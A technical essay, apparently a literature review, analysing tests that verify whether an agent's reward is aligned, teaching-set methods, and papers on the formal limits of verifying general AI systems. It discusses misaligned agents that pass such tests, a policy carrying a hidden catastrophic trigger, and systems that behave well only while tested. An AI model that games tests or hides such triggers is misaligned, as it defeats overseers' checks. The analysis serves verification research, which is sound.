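The test can fail an aligned agent. *Value Alignment Verification* says the test determines epsilon-alignment, but proves only that an agent that passes is aligned. The agent that values the middle state at 0.70 fails, even though it never loses more than 0.9 in any environment with the discount factor 0.9, and ε is 1. Any value between about 0.49 and 0.71 keeps the loss within 1, but the test accepts only values between 0.55 and 0.65, less than half of that range.

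With only one middle state, the tester could safely increase τ to 0.11, but with several, τ can increase much less. An agent might overvalue one state by 0.05 and undervalue another by 0.05, and then choose the first when the second is 0.1 better. The resulting loss can reach 0.9, close to the limit of 1. The tester could accept an error of 0.1 in one state if the other values were accurate, but the test checks each state separately, so the tester can't make such exceptions.

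Even an agent with exactly the tester's reward can fail when states tie for the worst reward. In the five-state environment, Start and Fork both have a reward of zero. The tester has to choose one of them as the worst state, say Start, and test Fork along with X and Y. For Fork, p_low is zero, so the gamble always leads to Start. The agent must stay in Fork to pass, but it is indifferent between staying in Fork and staying in Start. If it flips a coin, it fails half the time. On a grid where many water cells share the worst reward, an aligned agent that flips coins would almost always fail. States that share the best reward cause the same problem in the other environment.

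The tester can't accept either answer in these cases, because an agent that values Fork far below Start would pass, although it might give up a lot elsewhere to avoid Fork. A better fix is to add a small chance of moving to G whenever the agent stays in Fork. An agent with the tester's reward then strictly prefers to stay, and an agent that strongly dislikes Fork still leaves. This fix widens the tolerance slightly.

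### Misaligned agents that pass

The most serious exception is an agent with the same reward in every state. It is indifferent in both test environments, so it can stay in one and gamble in the other, and then do anything in other environments. It may choose the worst state over the best, which gives the tester 9 less reward. The proof fails for this agent because it divides by the difference between the agent's best and worst rewards, which is zero.

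Amin and Singh exclude constant rewards, but the theorem in *Value Alignment Verification* covers all rational agents. An agent with a constant reward counts as rational whatever it does, so it is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. A constant-reward agent that always stays would fail the test, and one that chooses by coin flip would rarely pass if there are many states. But a proof has to cover every agent, including one that breaks ties by gambling only when the chance of the best state is at least 60%.

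When the test is for exact alignment (ε = 0), an agent with the opposite of the tester's reward can also pass. Both gambles in the example then have a 60% chance of the best state. An agent with rewards of 0, −0.6 and −1 values staying and gambling equally, so it can give the right answer in both environments. Yet it would choose the tester's worst state over the best whenever it could. This contradicts the paper's statement that two environments can verify exact as well as approximate alignment. If ε is above zero, such an agent is no longer indifferent and fails.

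Two other mistakes are possible even with an ordinary agent, if the tester sets the tolerance incorrectly.

First, ε must be in normalised units, because the formula for τ applies to normalised rewards. Suppose the tester's rewards are 0, 6 and 10 instead of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the tester wants to limit the loss to 1 on that scale. Using ε = 1 in the formula gives the same gambles as before. An agent that values the middle state at 0.64 after normalisation would then pass, even though it can lose 3.6 on the tester's scale (0.36 in normalised units). The tester should divide ε by the difference between the best and worst rewards before using the formula, which here reduces τ to 0.005.

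The theorem allows the discount factor γ to vary between environments, but τ depends on it. The agent that values the middle state at 0.62 can lose 0.18 when γ is 0.9 and almost 2 when γ is 0.99, because a small error then matters for much longer. The tester must therefore calculate τ for the largest discount factor in the family. If the family includes every discount factor below 1, there is no largest one, and any difference in normalised reward causes a loss greater than ε in some environment, so no positive tolerance is safe.

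### An exact version

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the agent can report every action it considers optimal. In the approximate test, an agent with a constant reward would have to report both actions in every state, so the tester could fail it.

With such reports, a different pair of environments can test for exact alignment with no false positives or false negatives. In the first, each gamble's chance of the best state equals the tester's normalised reward, and the agent must be indifferent in every state. In the second, the agent chooses directly between the tester's best and worst states, and must strictly prefer the best. Indifference to all the gambles means that the agent's reward is the tester's reward multiplied by some number, plus a constant. The direct choice shows that this number is positive, which rules out constant and opposite rewards. The test still works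 when several states share the best or worst reward, because an aligned agent is indifferent in those states too. This holds for every discount factor.

This test has little practical use, though. An agent whose reward differs by a millionth in a single state would fail, and a trained agent is very unlikely to match the tester's reward that precisely.

### Rewards that depend on more than the state

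These results all assume that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose an agent has the tester's rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, plus a penalty of 10 for moving from the worst state to the middle one. Neither test environment allows this move, so the agent passes. In an environment where the only exit from the worst state leads to the middle one, the agent would stay in the worst state forever, and the tester would lose 5.4 in reward.

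Rewards on moves also limit what a learner can discover. As long as the discount factor stays the same, no choice of transition probabilities can reveal the potential shaping that Skalse and colleagues discuss. This is harmless for a tester until the discount factor changes. For example, suppose an agent receives 0.5 for each step in the middle state and loses 0.9 when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is a shaped version of the tester's reward, and the agent takes the gamble only when the chance of the best state is above 60%, as the tester would. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss on leaving matters less relative to future rewards, and the agent gambles whenever the chance is above 51%. The tester can lose almost 9 in reward as a result. So a tester who suspects shaping has to run the test with the discount factor that the agent will face in use.

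### How many answers two environments require

*Value Alignment Verification* contrasts its two queries with the logarithmic number of queries that Amin and Singh need to learn a reward. In both methods, one query returns the agent's whole policy in an environment. An agent that answers one state at a time would have to give two answers for every state except the best and the worst. The next table compares the two methods for a tolerance of 0.05. Its totals for learning include one answer for each pair of states in the knockouts and one for each gamble.

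| | Environments | Answers about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Verify, 1,000 states | 2 | 1,996 |
| Learn, 1,000 states | 24 | 5,990 |
| Verify, a million states | 2 | about 2 million |
| Learn, a million states | 44 | about 6 million |

Verification uses far fewer environments than learning, but the saving in answers is smaller, at about a third as many. Its advantage grows as the tolerance shrinks, because the learner needs one more environment each time the tolerance is halved and the tester does not. The test can still be long even though the number of queries is constant, because without the matrix test's assumption that a few known features determine the reward, the tester has to ask about every state.

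The number two is not fundamental either, since a tester who can design the actions needs only one environment for the approximate test. In the three-state example, the middle state could offer three actions:

- stay;
- take a gamble with a 60% chance of the best state;
- stay with probability 10/11, and otherwise take a gamble with a 65% chance of the best state.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the third action is best exactly when the agent assigns the middle state a value between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester can give every other middle state three actions of the same kind, so a single policy is enough to answer both questions. The exceptions for constant rewards and ties still apply.

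### Learners with more control, or less

The number of queries that verification saves over learning depends on what the learner can control. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extended the earlier work to tasks that add a known reward to the person's hidden one. For a self-driving car, the known reward might be for parking successfully, while the hidden one covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers.

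If the learner can choose the known reward, it can keep using the same environment. Every state offers a choice between staying and moving to a fixed reference state. The learner adds a bonus or penalty for staying, sees what the person does, and adjusts the amount by binary search. It no longer has to find the best and worst states, so the number of demonstrations depends only on the desired accuracy. For hidden rewards between −1 and 1, with the reference state's reward set to zero, five demonstrations determine the rewards of all other states to within 0.05. The known reward also serves as a unit of measurement, so the learner recovers both the scale and the shape of the hidden reward.

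Constant hidden rewards are also no longer a special case, because a person who doesn't care about any state will follow the bonuses. A tester could use the same idea to catch an indifferent agent by offering it a small bonus for moving to the worst state. But an aligned agent whose rewards are all tiny might also take the bonus, and the tester doesn't know the scale of the agent's rewards in advance.

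Learning is much harder if someone else chooses the tasks. In that version, the agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person corrects it only if its loss exceeds ε. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε)

such mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards and the logarithm is natural. With ten unknown rewards and an ε of 0.05, this is about 1,200. They also prove that in the worst case, every algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). Even then, the agent may never learn the hidden reward, since the tasks may keep repeating the same choices. It can do well on familiar tasks for a long time and still fail on a new one, which is a reason for a tester not to treat a long record without corrections as a pass.

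The comparison with learning also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If the agent takes the better of two actions, each answer shows only which side of a threshold its value lies on. An agent that acts partly at random can reveal more. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that balance earning reward against varying their actions. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and the ratio between two probabilities shows how much more it values one action than the other.

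Observing the exact probabilities in one environment still leaves one unknown number per state, because any set of state values is compatible with some reward on states and actions. A second environment with the same reward adds another unknown value per state, but it also adds equations, since the reward for each state and action must match in both environments. Rolland and colleagues write these equations as a matrix with two columns per state. They prove that the reward is determined, up to an added constant, exactly when the rank of the matrix is one less than the number of columns.

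For these agents, two environments can be enough to learn the reward, so verification doesn't need fewer environments than learning does. If the reward depends only on the state, even one environment can be enough to learn it. But when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, the learner can't identify some rewards however many environments it observes.

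### Building the test environments

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to change an agent's environment arbitrarily. To test a car, for example, the tester would need to let it remain in any traffic situation indefinitely, or send it immediately to the best or worst possible one, with exactly the right probabilities. A simulator could do this, but the car would also have to know those probabilities and plan for them. A neural network trained to steer on ordinary roads can't do this, so its answers would reveal little about its reward. The test suits systems that can work out a policy from a description of a new environment. A tester who cannot build such environments has to choose from a fixed list of realistic ones, as the teacher does in Larian and colleagues' work.

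## Choosing environments that expose what one environment hides

A tester who cannot build environments may still have a list of them, such as the floor plans of fifty buildings where a robot will work. For this case, *Value Alignment Verification* suggests computing the aligned reward polytope of each environment and taking their intersection. The paper describes this in only a few sentences and leaves the details to future work. Larian and colleagues have since studied the corresponding problem in teaching, which is how to convey one reward that holds across many environments.

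### Intersecting the polytopes

Suppose the tester has the weights (1, 0.5, 0.2) and a list of three environments.

| Environment | Choices | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the five-state environment) | G in one step or X in two; X or Y in one step | 9w_G > 8.1w_X; w_X > w_Y |
| 2 | G or X in one step | w_G > w_X |
| 3 | G or X in one step; Y in one step or X in two | w_G > w_X; 8.1w_X > 9w_Y |

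The tester pools the constraints and uses linear programming to remove redundant ones. In this case, all four distinct constraints are necessary. For example, an agent with weights (−0.95, −1, −2) prefers G to X in a direct choice, but in the first environment it takes the detour to X to delay its losses.

If each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, 17.5% of agents pass in the first environment and 16.3% pass in all three. So about 7% of the agents that pass in the first environment, including the one with weights (1, 1.05, 0), are misaligned in at least one of the others.

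The intersection is exact for the whole list if the tester has no harmful ties in any environment. It also takes little compute. The tester solves one planning problem per environment, and fifty 6 by 6 grids with four actions and one best action per cell give at most 5,400 rows. But each added environment could introduce a harmful tie, and a single tie can let a misaligned agent pass.

A long list of environments also makes exact alignment a stricter standard, because at least one is likely to contain a choice that hardly matters. Suppose an environment offers either X for certain or a gamble with a 49% chance of G and otherwise nothing. The tester values X at 4.5 and the gamble at 4.41. An agent with weights (1, 0.48, 0.2) takes the gamble and fails the whole test, even though its choice loses only 0.09 by the tester's values.

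### Four kinds of feedback

Larian and colleagues consider four ways a person can teach a reward. A demonstration shows the best behaviour from some state. A comparison identifies the better of two trajectories. A correction replaces the agent's trajectory with a better one from the same starting state. An emergency stop halts the agent, which then stays where it is.

If the person never makes mistakes, each of these shows that one trajectory is at least as good as another, which gives the half-space constraint

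w·(Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0.

In the five-state environment, demonstrating c at Fork gives the constraint w_X ≥ w_Y. If an agent goes through Fork to Y and the teacher corrects it by sending it to G instead, the correction gives 9w_G ≥ 8.1w_Y. This teacher has no use for emergency stops, because staying at Start or Fork earns nothing and every exit leads to something better. A teacher who disliked Y would stop an agent heading there from Fork, but the stop would show only that w_Y is not positive. Larian and colleagues prove that a stop can constrain only the features along the trajectory it interrupts.

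Demonstrations constrain the reward most per item because each one contains many comparisons. A ten-step demonstration in a grid with four actions gives up to 30 half-spaces, while an item of any other type gives one. Larian and colleagues measured this in a small grid with white and grey cells, drawing 100 random sets of feedback for each budget from 1 to 20 items. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards at every budget, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With only two features, the region is a wedge with at most two sides, so a single demonstration can narrow it almost as far as possible. The advantage could differ with more features.

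With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region of possible rewards because they can rank all trajectories, including pairs of poor ones that demonstrations never rank. Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but in their measurements comparisons only came close to demonstrations, starting at about 15 items.

The proof that comparisons are the strongest type relies on the other types being special cases of comparisons. The printed definitions need two repairs. Those for corrections and stops omit the condition that the person prefers the new trajectory. Without it, every stop would count as an improvement, which would rule out the teacher's own weights. The definition of comparisons leaves out ties. If the teacher's weights are (1, 0.5, 0.5), demonstrating both c and d at Fork forces w_X to equal w_Y, but ranking all the trajectories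 that continue forever still permits (1, 0.5, 0.51) if ties are left out. Letting people report ties fixes this.

The extra strength of comparisons is partly a drawback for a tester, because questions about poor trajectories can cause aligned agents to fail. This becomes less of a problem as the list of environments grows. For example, the question comparing the path from Start through Fork to X with the path from Fork to Y was too strict for the five-state environment, but it gives exactly the constraint that the third environment requires, 8.1w_X > 9w_Y.

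### What no amount of feedback can reveal

Some differences between rewards never show up in a given environment, whatever the person says about it. For example, if a self-driving car only meets people and dogs together, adding any multiple of (−1, 1) to its weights for people and dogs changes no comparison. An environment with a stray dog exposes the difference.

More generally, Larian and colleagues prove that if some feature difference between trajectories in a second environment cannot be built by adding and scaling the differences possible in the first, then some reward agrees with every possible piece of feedback in the first environment and contradicts some feedback in the second. The proof constructs this reward as in the car example, by choosing a direction u at right angles to every difference in the first environment but not to all those in the second, and adding enough of u to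 the true weights to reverse a comparison.

A reversed comparison between trajectories does not cause bad behaviour if every state in the second environment has only one exit, because the agent never has a choice to make. The ambiguity matters to a tester when some state has a single best trajectory and an alternative that differs from it along u, because adding or subtracting enough of u then makes the agent prefer the alternative.

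The tester can easily remove this kind of ambiguity if the list contains the right environments. Each useful environment adds at least one new direction, so with d features the tester needs at most d environments to cover every direction the list can reveal.

Larian and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two grids that arrange the same white and grey cells differently. Every reward consistent with optimal behaviour in the first grid is also consistent with optimal behaviour in the second, but the reverse is not true. A learner taught in the first grid can therefore work in both, while one taught only in the second may fail in the first. A tester should also prefer the first grid, because an agent that passes there will also pass in the second.

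However, these grids do not satisfy the theorem's condition. With only two features, the condition requires all the differences in one grid to lie along a single line and some in the other grid to lie off it. Both grids let an agent stay on either colour or head for the exit, so both produce the same set of directions. Someone who only watches optimal behaviour in the second grid misses information that comparisons within that grid could partly reveal. Similarly, in the five-state environment, asking the agent with weights (1, 1.05, 0) whether it would rather start in G or in X would reveal its misalignment.

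The illustration is still useful because a teacher or tester can often see only behaviour. Larian and colleagues repeated it with 200 random six-cell layouts and found that the range of rewards consistent with optimal behaviour varied widely and tended to be larger in layouts with more grey cells.

### Environments first, feedback second

Their teaching method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), extends SCOT's greedy covering to a list of environments.

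1. List every distinct half-space constraint that any available feedback could produce in any training environment.
2. Pick the environment that can produce the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments cover the list.
3. Within those environments, pick the piece of feedback that covers the most remaining constraints, and repeat.

Of the three environments above, HSCOT picks the first and third, which cover two constraints each. One-step demonstrations at the four choices then cover all the constraints.

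HSCOT prioritises using few environments over using little feedback. If one environment could produce all the constraints with ten demonstrations, and two others could together do so with one demonstration each, HSCOT would use the single environment. This makes sense when moving a robot to a new building takes more effort than collecting another demonstration. A tester working in simulation might prefer to minimise the number of questions directly.

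### The experiments

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two domains with deterministic moves. One consisted of 6 by 6 grids. The other, LavaMiniGrid, had layouts with lava and four features: distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava, and a cost per step. In each domain they generated 50 environments with the same reward, held out 10, and taught with the other 40. They repeated the experiment ten times with new environments. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same number of feedback items as HSCOT, but at random.

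A learner inferred a reward from the feedback, and the loss of the resulting behaviour was measured in held-out environments. With HSCOT, the loss was zero in the grids for every type of feedback and close to zero in LavaMiniGrid. Uniform teaching did worse in every case. In LavaMiniGrid, its random comparisons did even worse than its random emergency stops. This is because two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, whereas people stop a robot just before it enters lava. A tester who asks random preference questions would have the same problem.

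HSCOT also used fewer environments on average.

| Feedback | Grids, HSCOT | Grids, uniform | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

These counts suggest that the teaching sets were very short. Uniform teaching with comparisons reached 7.2 different grids, about as many as eight random draws from 40 would reach, and HSCOT had the same budget. Eight comparisons give only eight half-spaces, which could cover the whole list only if the program had first removed redundant constraints, but the description of HSCOT mentions removing only duplicates. If this reading is right, about eight preference questions might be enough to test an agent in 40 grids.

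HSCOT covered all the constraints in every setting, which is expected because it runs until everything is covered. Uniform teaching covered a small fraction. Full coverage does not ensure good behaviour, however. In a set of maps showing all 50 LavaMiniGrid layouts, the average loss was 0.188 for emergency stops and zero for the other three types of feedback. Covering everything that stops can convey can still leave the reward too uncertain.

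Larian and colleagues conclude that choosing environments strategically is critical. Their comparison with uniform teaching doesn't isolate the effect of that choice, because HSCOT chooses both the environments and the feedback well. A fairer baseline would use random environments with well-chosen feedback.

### Other ways to choose environments

HSCOT treats all constraints as equally important. A tester who allows a loss of up to ε could instead look for the agent that passes the questions so far and would cause the largest loss anywhere on the list, then add a question that catches it. With ε = 2.5, the tester in the example needs the constraint w_G > w_X, since violating it causes a loss of 4.5, but can leave out 8.1w_X > 9w_Y, since violating that causes a loss of only 2.25. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar rule for learning, selecting the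 environment where the learner's remaining uncertainty about the reward could cause the largest loss.

Searching for environments that expose an agent's wrong goal matters most when they are rare. If only 1% of environments expose it, a random sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an adversary chose training levels for simple games, looking for those where the agent's return fell furthest below the best possible. In most cases, it chose levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one far more often than chance. In one game, agents trained this way learned the intended goal even when only 1% of the original levels made that distinction.

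*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest guarantees for choosing from a fixed list of environments. Its learner cycles through all the environments, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the one where it expects to learn most. After the first phase, the bound on its worst loss across the list shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations and doesn't depend on the list's length. Environments outside the list may add a loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from directions that no environment on the list reveals.

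In an experiment with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. Choosing environments helps most when some of the listed environments are much more distinctive than others. Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. With a list of that kind, the worst loss was 0.126 with active choice and 0.196 with cycling. When all the listed environments were about equally different, the worst loss was 0.029 with active choice and 0.032 with cycling.

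A tester can't use this method unchanged. A verification test should be fixed in advance and work for every agent, but this method chooses the next environment based on earlier answers (Villin and colleagues also describe a variant that chooses all the environments beforehand). The method also assumes an expert who acts partly at random and makes worse mistakes less often. Even in a maze whose goals are all blocked, such an expert would wander evenly, which shows that the open cells are equally good. A rational agent in the same maze is indifferent and may always turn left, which shows nothing about its reward.

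### From a teaching set to a test

The environments and constraints that HSCOT selects could serve as a question set. The tester would place the agent in each selected environment and, for each necessary constraint, ask which of two trajectories it prefers. For the test to be sound, the constraints must be strict, whereas HSCOT's allow equality, and the questions must come from the rows of the matrix test, so that aligned agents don't fail.

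Demonstrations lose much of their advantage in a test because an agent's answer about its action doesn't establish the same half-spaces as a teacher's demonstration of that action.

The low losses in the experiments do not show that such a test would work either, because they concern only the one reward the learner picked. Larian and colleagues used a max-margin learner, which looks for a reward that separates good behaviour from bad as widely as possible. If such a learner is given only the two constraints from the five-state environment and picks the weights furthest from both planes, about (1, 0.05, −0.95), it acts perfectly in the other two environments as well. But 7% of the rewards that satisfy the same constraints lead to mistakes there, and an agent under test could have one of those rewards.

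To evaluate the test, researchers would need to give it to many agents, including some with weights close to the boundaries, and compute how each agent behaves in environments that the test does not use. They could then report how often misaligned agents pass and aligned ones fail. These environments should be a random sample of those the agent will face. The test's own environments are not, because HSCOT picks them for being unusual. No published study appears to have done this.

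The closest related work, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), tests people. It runs SCOT over many environments that share a reward and shows people the demonstrations SCOT chooses. In one task, a delivery robot's penalty for entering mud is three times its penalty for making a move. If the robot takes a two-step detour around a patch of mud, the mud penalty must be at least twice the move penalty. Only another environment, such as one where the robot goes through mud instead of taking a four-step detour, can show that the mud penalty is at most four times the move penalty.

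Participants had to find the robot's best path in new environments. The researchers rated a question as harder if fewer reward functions led to the right answer. Across 162 participants, 89% of answers to easy questions were optimal, compared with 68% for medium questions and 36% for hard ones. A tester could use the same rating to find questions that a misaligned agent is unlikely to answer correctly by luck.

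Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests of particular half-space constraints to the teaching. When people in one group missed a constraint, they had to answer new questions about it until they got one right. In six unseen environments, this group's answers fell short of the best possible reward by 0.24 on average, a shortfall 43% smaller than that of a group that had only watched demonstrations. They fell short even though everyone in the group had eventually answered correctly on every constraint they were tested on. People guess, forget and plan imperfectly, so a right answer on each constraint did not guarantee right behaviour in a new environment. The same may be true of a trained agent that is not fully rational.

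## Whether such guarantees can extend to general AI systems

A large language model has no known list of reward features, and nobody can write out its environment state by state. Without these, assuming that the model is rational does not help. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is rational under some reward, such as one that gives 1 for the action the system takes in each situation and 0 for any other action. The exact tests could use rationality only because they also limited the reward to a few known features.

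The tester of a general AI system has no exact standard to test against. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, points out that there is no agreed function for scoring a system's alignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI systems. Settling on a standard can also be difficult. Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, proves that with enough people or objectives, no amount of computing power avoids the overhead of reaching approximate agreement.

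Three papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that verification would fail even with a precise standard. Each makes a correct basic point but also some claims that do not hold.

### Soundness, generality and tractability

Agarwal treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs, fixed by its parameters. An alignment objective gives each system a score between 0 and 1, and a system counts as aligned if its score is high enough. A verifier examines the system and returns a verdict. Agarwal wants it to be

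- sound, so that every system it certifies is aligned;
- general, so that it certifies every aligned system and the certificate covers every possible input;
- tractable, so that its running time is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

Soundness rules out false positives, and generality rules out false negatives. Agarwal claims that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three, and gives one lemma for each pair.

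The first lemma is enough to prove the theorem. A sound and general verifier has to settle whether a property holds on every input. For ordinary feedforward networks, this is NP-hard even when the property is a simple linear inequality on the outputs, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. Transformers that can write out unlimited intermediate steps can imitate any computer program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A verifier with all three properties would solve these problems quickly.

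The second lemma is unsound. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs, so the network also behaves identically in new conditions. Agarwal argues that the original and swapped networks can still differ in alignment, because internal structure determines how a system behaves in new conditions. The supporting example is an agent that learned to run to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin there, but that agent matches a coin-seeking agent only on the training levels.

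The theorem's conditions also contradict each other, since they require alignment to depend only on behaviour and also to differ between systems that behave identically. And the lemma's proof never uses the running time, so it would rule out even the slow verifier that Agarwal builds to show that soundness and generality are compatible. (A later version, *No Certificate for Alignment*, has two independent impossibilities in its title.)

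According to the third lemma, a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and some other system gives the same answers to those queries but misbehaves on other inputs. This is true if the verifier sees only the answers, but one that reads the system's parameters can prove facts about infinitely many inputs at once, as Agarwal's slow verifier does.

### A safety check as hard as logic

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, defines a policy's alignment error as the share of inputs on which it does harm. The main computational result assumes that a system can implement any true-or-false function of an m-bit input. For any logical formula with m variables, such a system can therefore implement a policy that reads a true or false value for each variable and acts safely exactly when those values make the formula true. This policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true under every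 assignment of values. Checking this is coNP-complete, so again no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP.

One harmful input out of 2ᵐ gives an error of 2⁻ᵐ, and the proof works for any tolerance below that. Because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as the system grows, the proof covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ only up to 29 bits, where a computer can check all 537 million inputs. Yao wrongly argues that this tolerance, which high-stakes uses may require, falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system.

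For longer inputs, it may still be hard to decide exactly whether a policy's error is within the tolerance. But a tester who accepts some margin can test random inputs instead. If about 3 billion of them produce no harmful output, the tester can be 95% confident that the error is below 10⁻⁹, however long the inputs are.

Yao also claims that safe networks have zero volume among all networks. Yao argues that unsafe networks lie arbitrarily close to every safe one because a small change to a network can reduce its safety margin. That follows only for networks whose margin is exactly the required minimum. If the margin is larger, every sufficiently small change leaves the network safe. In an experiment that Yao presents as support, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) were safe. If the safe policies had zero volume, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

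A further theorem concerns a policy with a hidden trigger. The policy contains a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and acts catastrophically whenever the first bit of the output is 1. Yao concludes that verification takes exponential time, but this trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so ten random inputs would expose the policy with a probability of about 99.9%. The worrying case is a trigger that fires on a single secret 128-bit input, which a tester who tried a billion random inputs would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding.

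### Programs that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models the system as an arbitrary computer program and the standard it must meet as a set of permitted functions. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for every fixed program. Limiting the system to finite hardware does not help if the certificate must cover every possible finite configuration, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in all finite structures. For one given configuration, an algorithm exists but may be too slow to use.

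A tester usually has only one configuration to check. Even when there are infinitely many cases, a test can sometimes cover them. The test with two specially built environments covers every environment with the same states, apart from its exceptions, because a rational agent's reward determines what it does in all of them.

The newer part of the argument is about self-modification, modeled as an update rule that replaces each program with another. If the rule meets certain conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, since whether the update preserves a program's status is itself a property of what the program computes.

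The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe, and that only systems that have stopped changing can therefore have a lasting certificate. Suppose that a program that never halts counts as unsafe, and that the rule replaces every program with one that never halts. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, yet "it will become unsafe" is the correct prediction for every safe program. The difficulty in the theorem was in finding out whether the current program is safe, which is already known in the cases the conclusion covers.

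A single proof can also remain valid while a system keeps changing. A heating controller might learn a new target temperature every night but pass each command through a fixed limiter, so a proof that the limiter keeps commands within a safe range would still hold. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates takes a system outside the theorem's scope but somewhat reduces its capacity for self-improvement.

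Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, and that this supervisor would then need its own supervisor. In the matrix test, however, the tester uses a single multiplication to check an agent that may be a far better planner. To do this, the tester needs a short, reliable description of what determines the agent's choices.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed, sound verifier will fail to certify some interactions that comply with a policy, because they are too complex. These false negatives cannot arise if a terminating program can check each interaction for compliance with the policy, since the verifier can run that program and use the run as its proof.

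### What the exact tests assume instead

The hard cases in these papers differ in detail, but the exact tests exclude all of them by assumption.

| Why a general system is hard to verify | What the exact tests assume |
|---|---|
| One untested input can have any answer | A rational agent whose reward uses a few known features |
| The inputs are too many to list | A known environment, written out state by state |
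| The system can run any program | Finitely many states and actions |
| The system can rewrite itself | A reward that stays the same |

The first row matters most because a rational agent's choices at different decision points all depend on the same reward, while a neural network's choices need not be linked in this way.

The results in the second row measure problem size differently. Planning takes polynomial time in the number of states, but a room with 100 light switches has about 10³⁰ states, too many for this calculation to be feasible. Yao measures the problem's size by the 100 switches. The exact tests are fast partly because someone has already done the exponential work of listing the states, or because the environment is small.

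Agarwal suggests that interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, could help. An interpretability method would have to turn a network's parameters into a description that stays the same when neurons are swapped but differs between networks whose alignment differs. Reward weights would be one such description if the network had them. Researchers would also have to prove that the network acts on those weights in every situation, which is much harder than finding internal activity that correlates with a feature.

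### Worst cases and typical systems

A worst-case theorem shows that no method works for every system, but as Großmann notes, it does not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. Agarwal mentions neural network verification tools that take exponential time in the worst case but are practical for networks of moderate size. Similarly, finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, but the greedy method solved a family of artificial cases exactly.

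Yao defends the focus on worst cases on the grounds that a capable system with the wrong goal searches for edge cases, that it may behave well only while people are testing it, and that one failure could be irreversible. These are good reasons to test with inputs chosen by an adversary as well as random ones. But the theorems don't show how often training produces a system with a hidden exception. That is an empirical question, and formulas encoded in a policy by hand are poor evidence about it. The theorems do mean that passing a finite number of tests doesn't prove a large network is aligned.

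### The refuted hypothesis

None of the three papers names the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many hardness results in computer science assumed. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential algorithm that also counts the solutions, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean.

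The main theorems still hold. The undecidability results need no such assumption, and the others assume only that P differs from NP or from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Two stronger statements are less certain.

Gumbau Mezquita states that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no subexponential verifier. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time verifiers, and a verifier's running time could fall between polynomial and exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have been the natural way to close this gap, but it has been refuted. Yao's exponential bound for hidden triggers needs pseudorandom functions that take exponential time to break. The refutation does not rule out all such functions, but it makes assuming they exist less safe, because finding a secret key can be written as a 3-SAT problem.

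OpenAI's algorithm doesn't let anyone verify a network faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

### Guarantees from random samples

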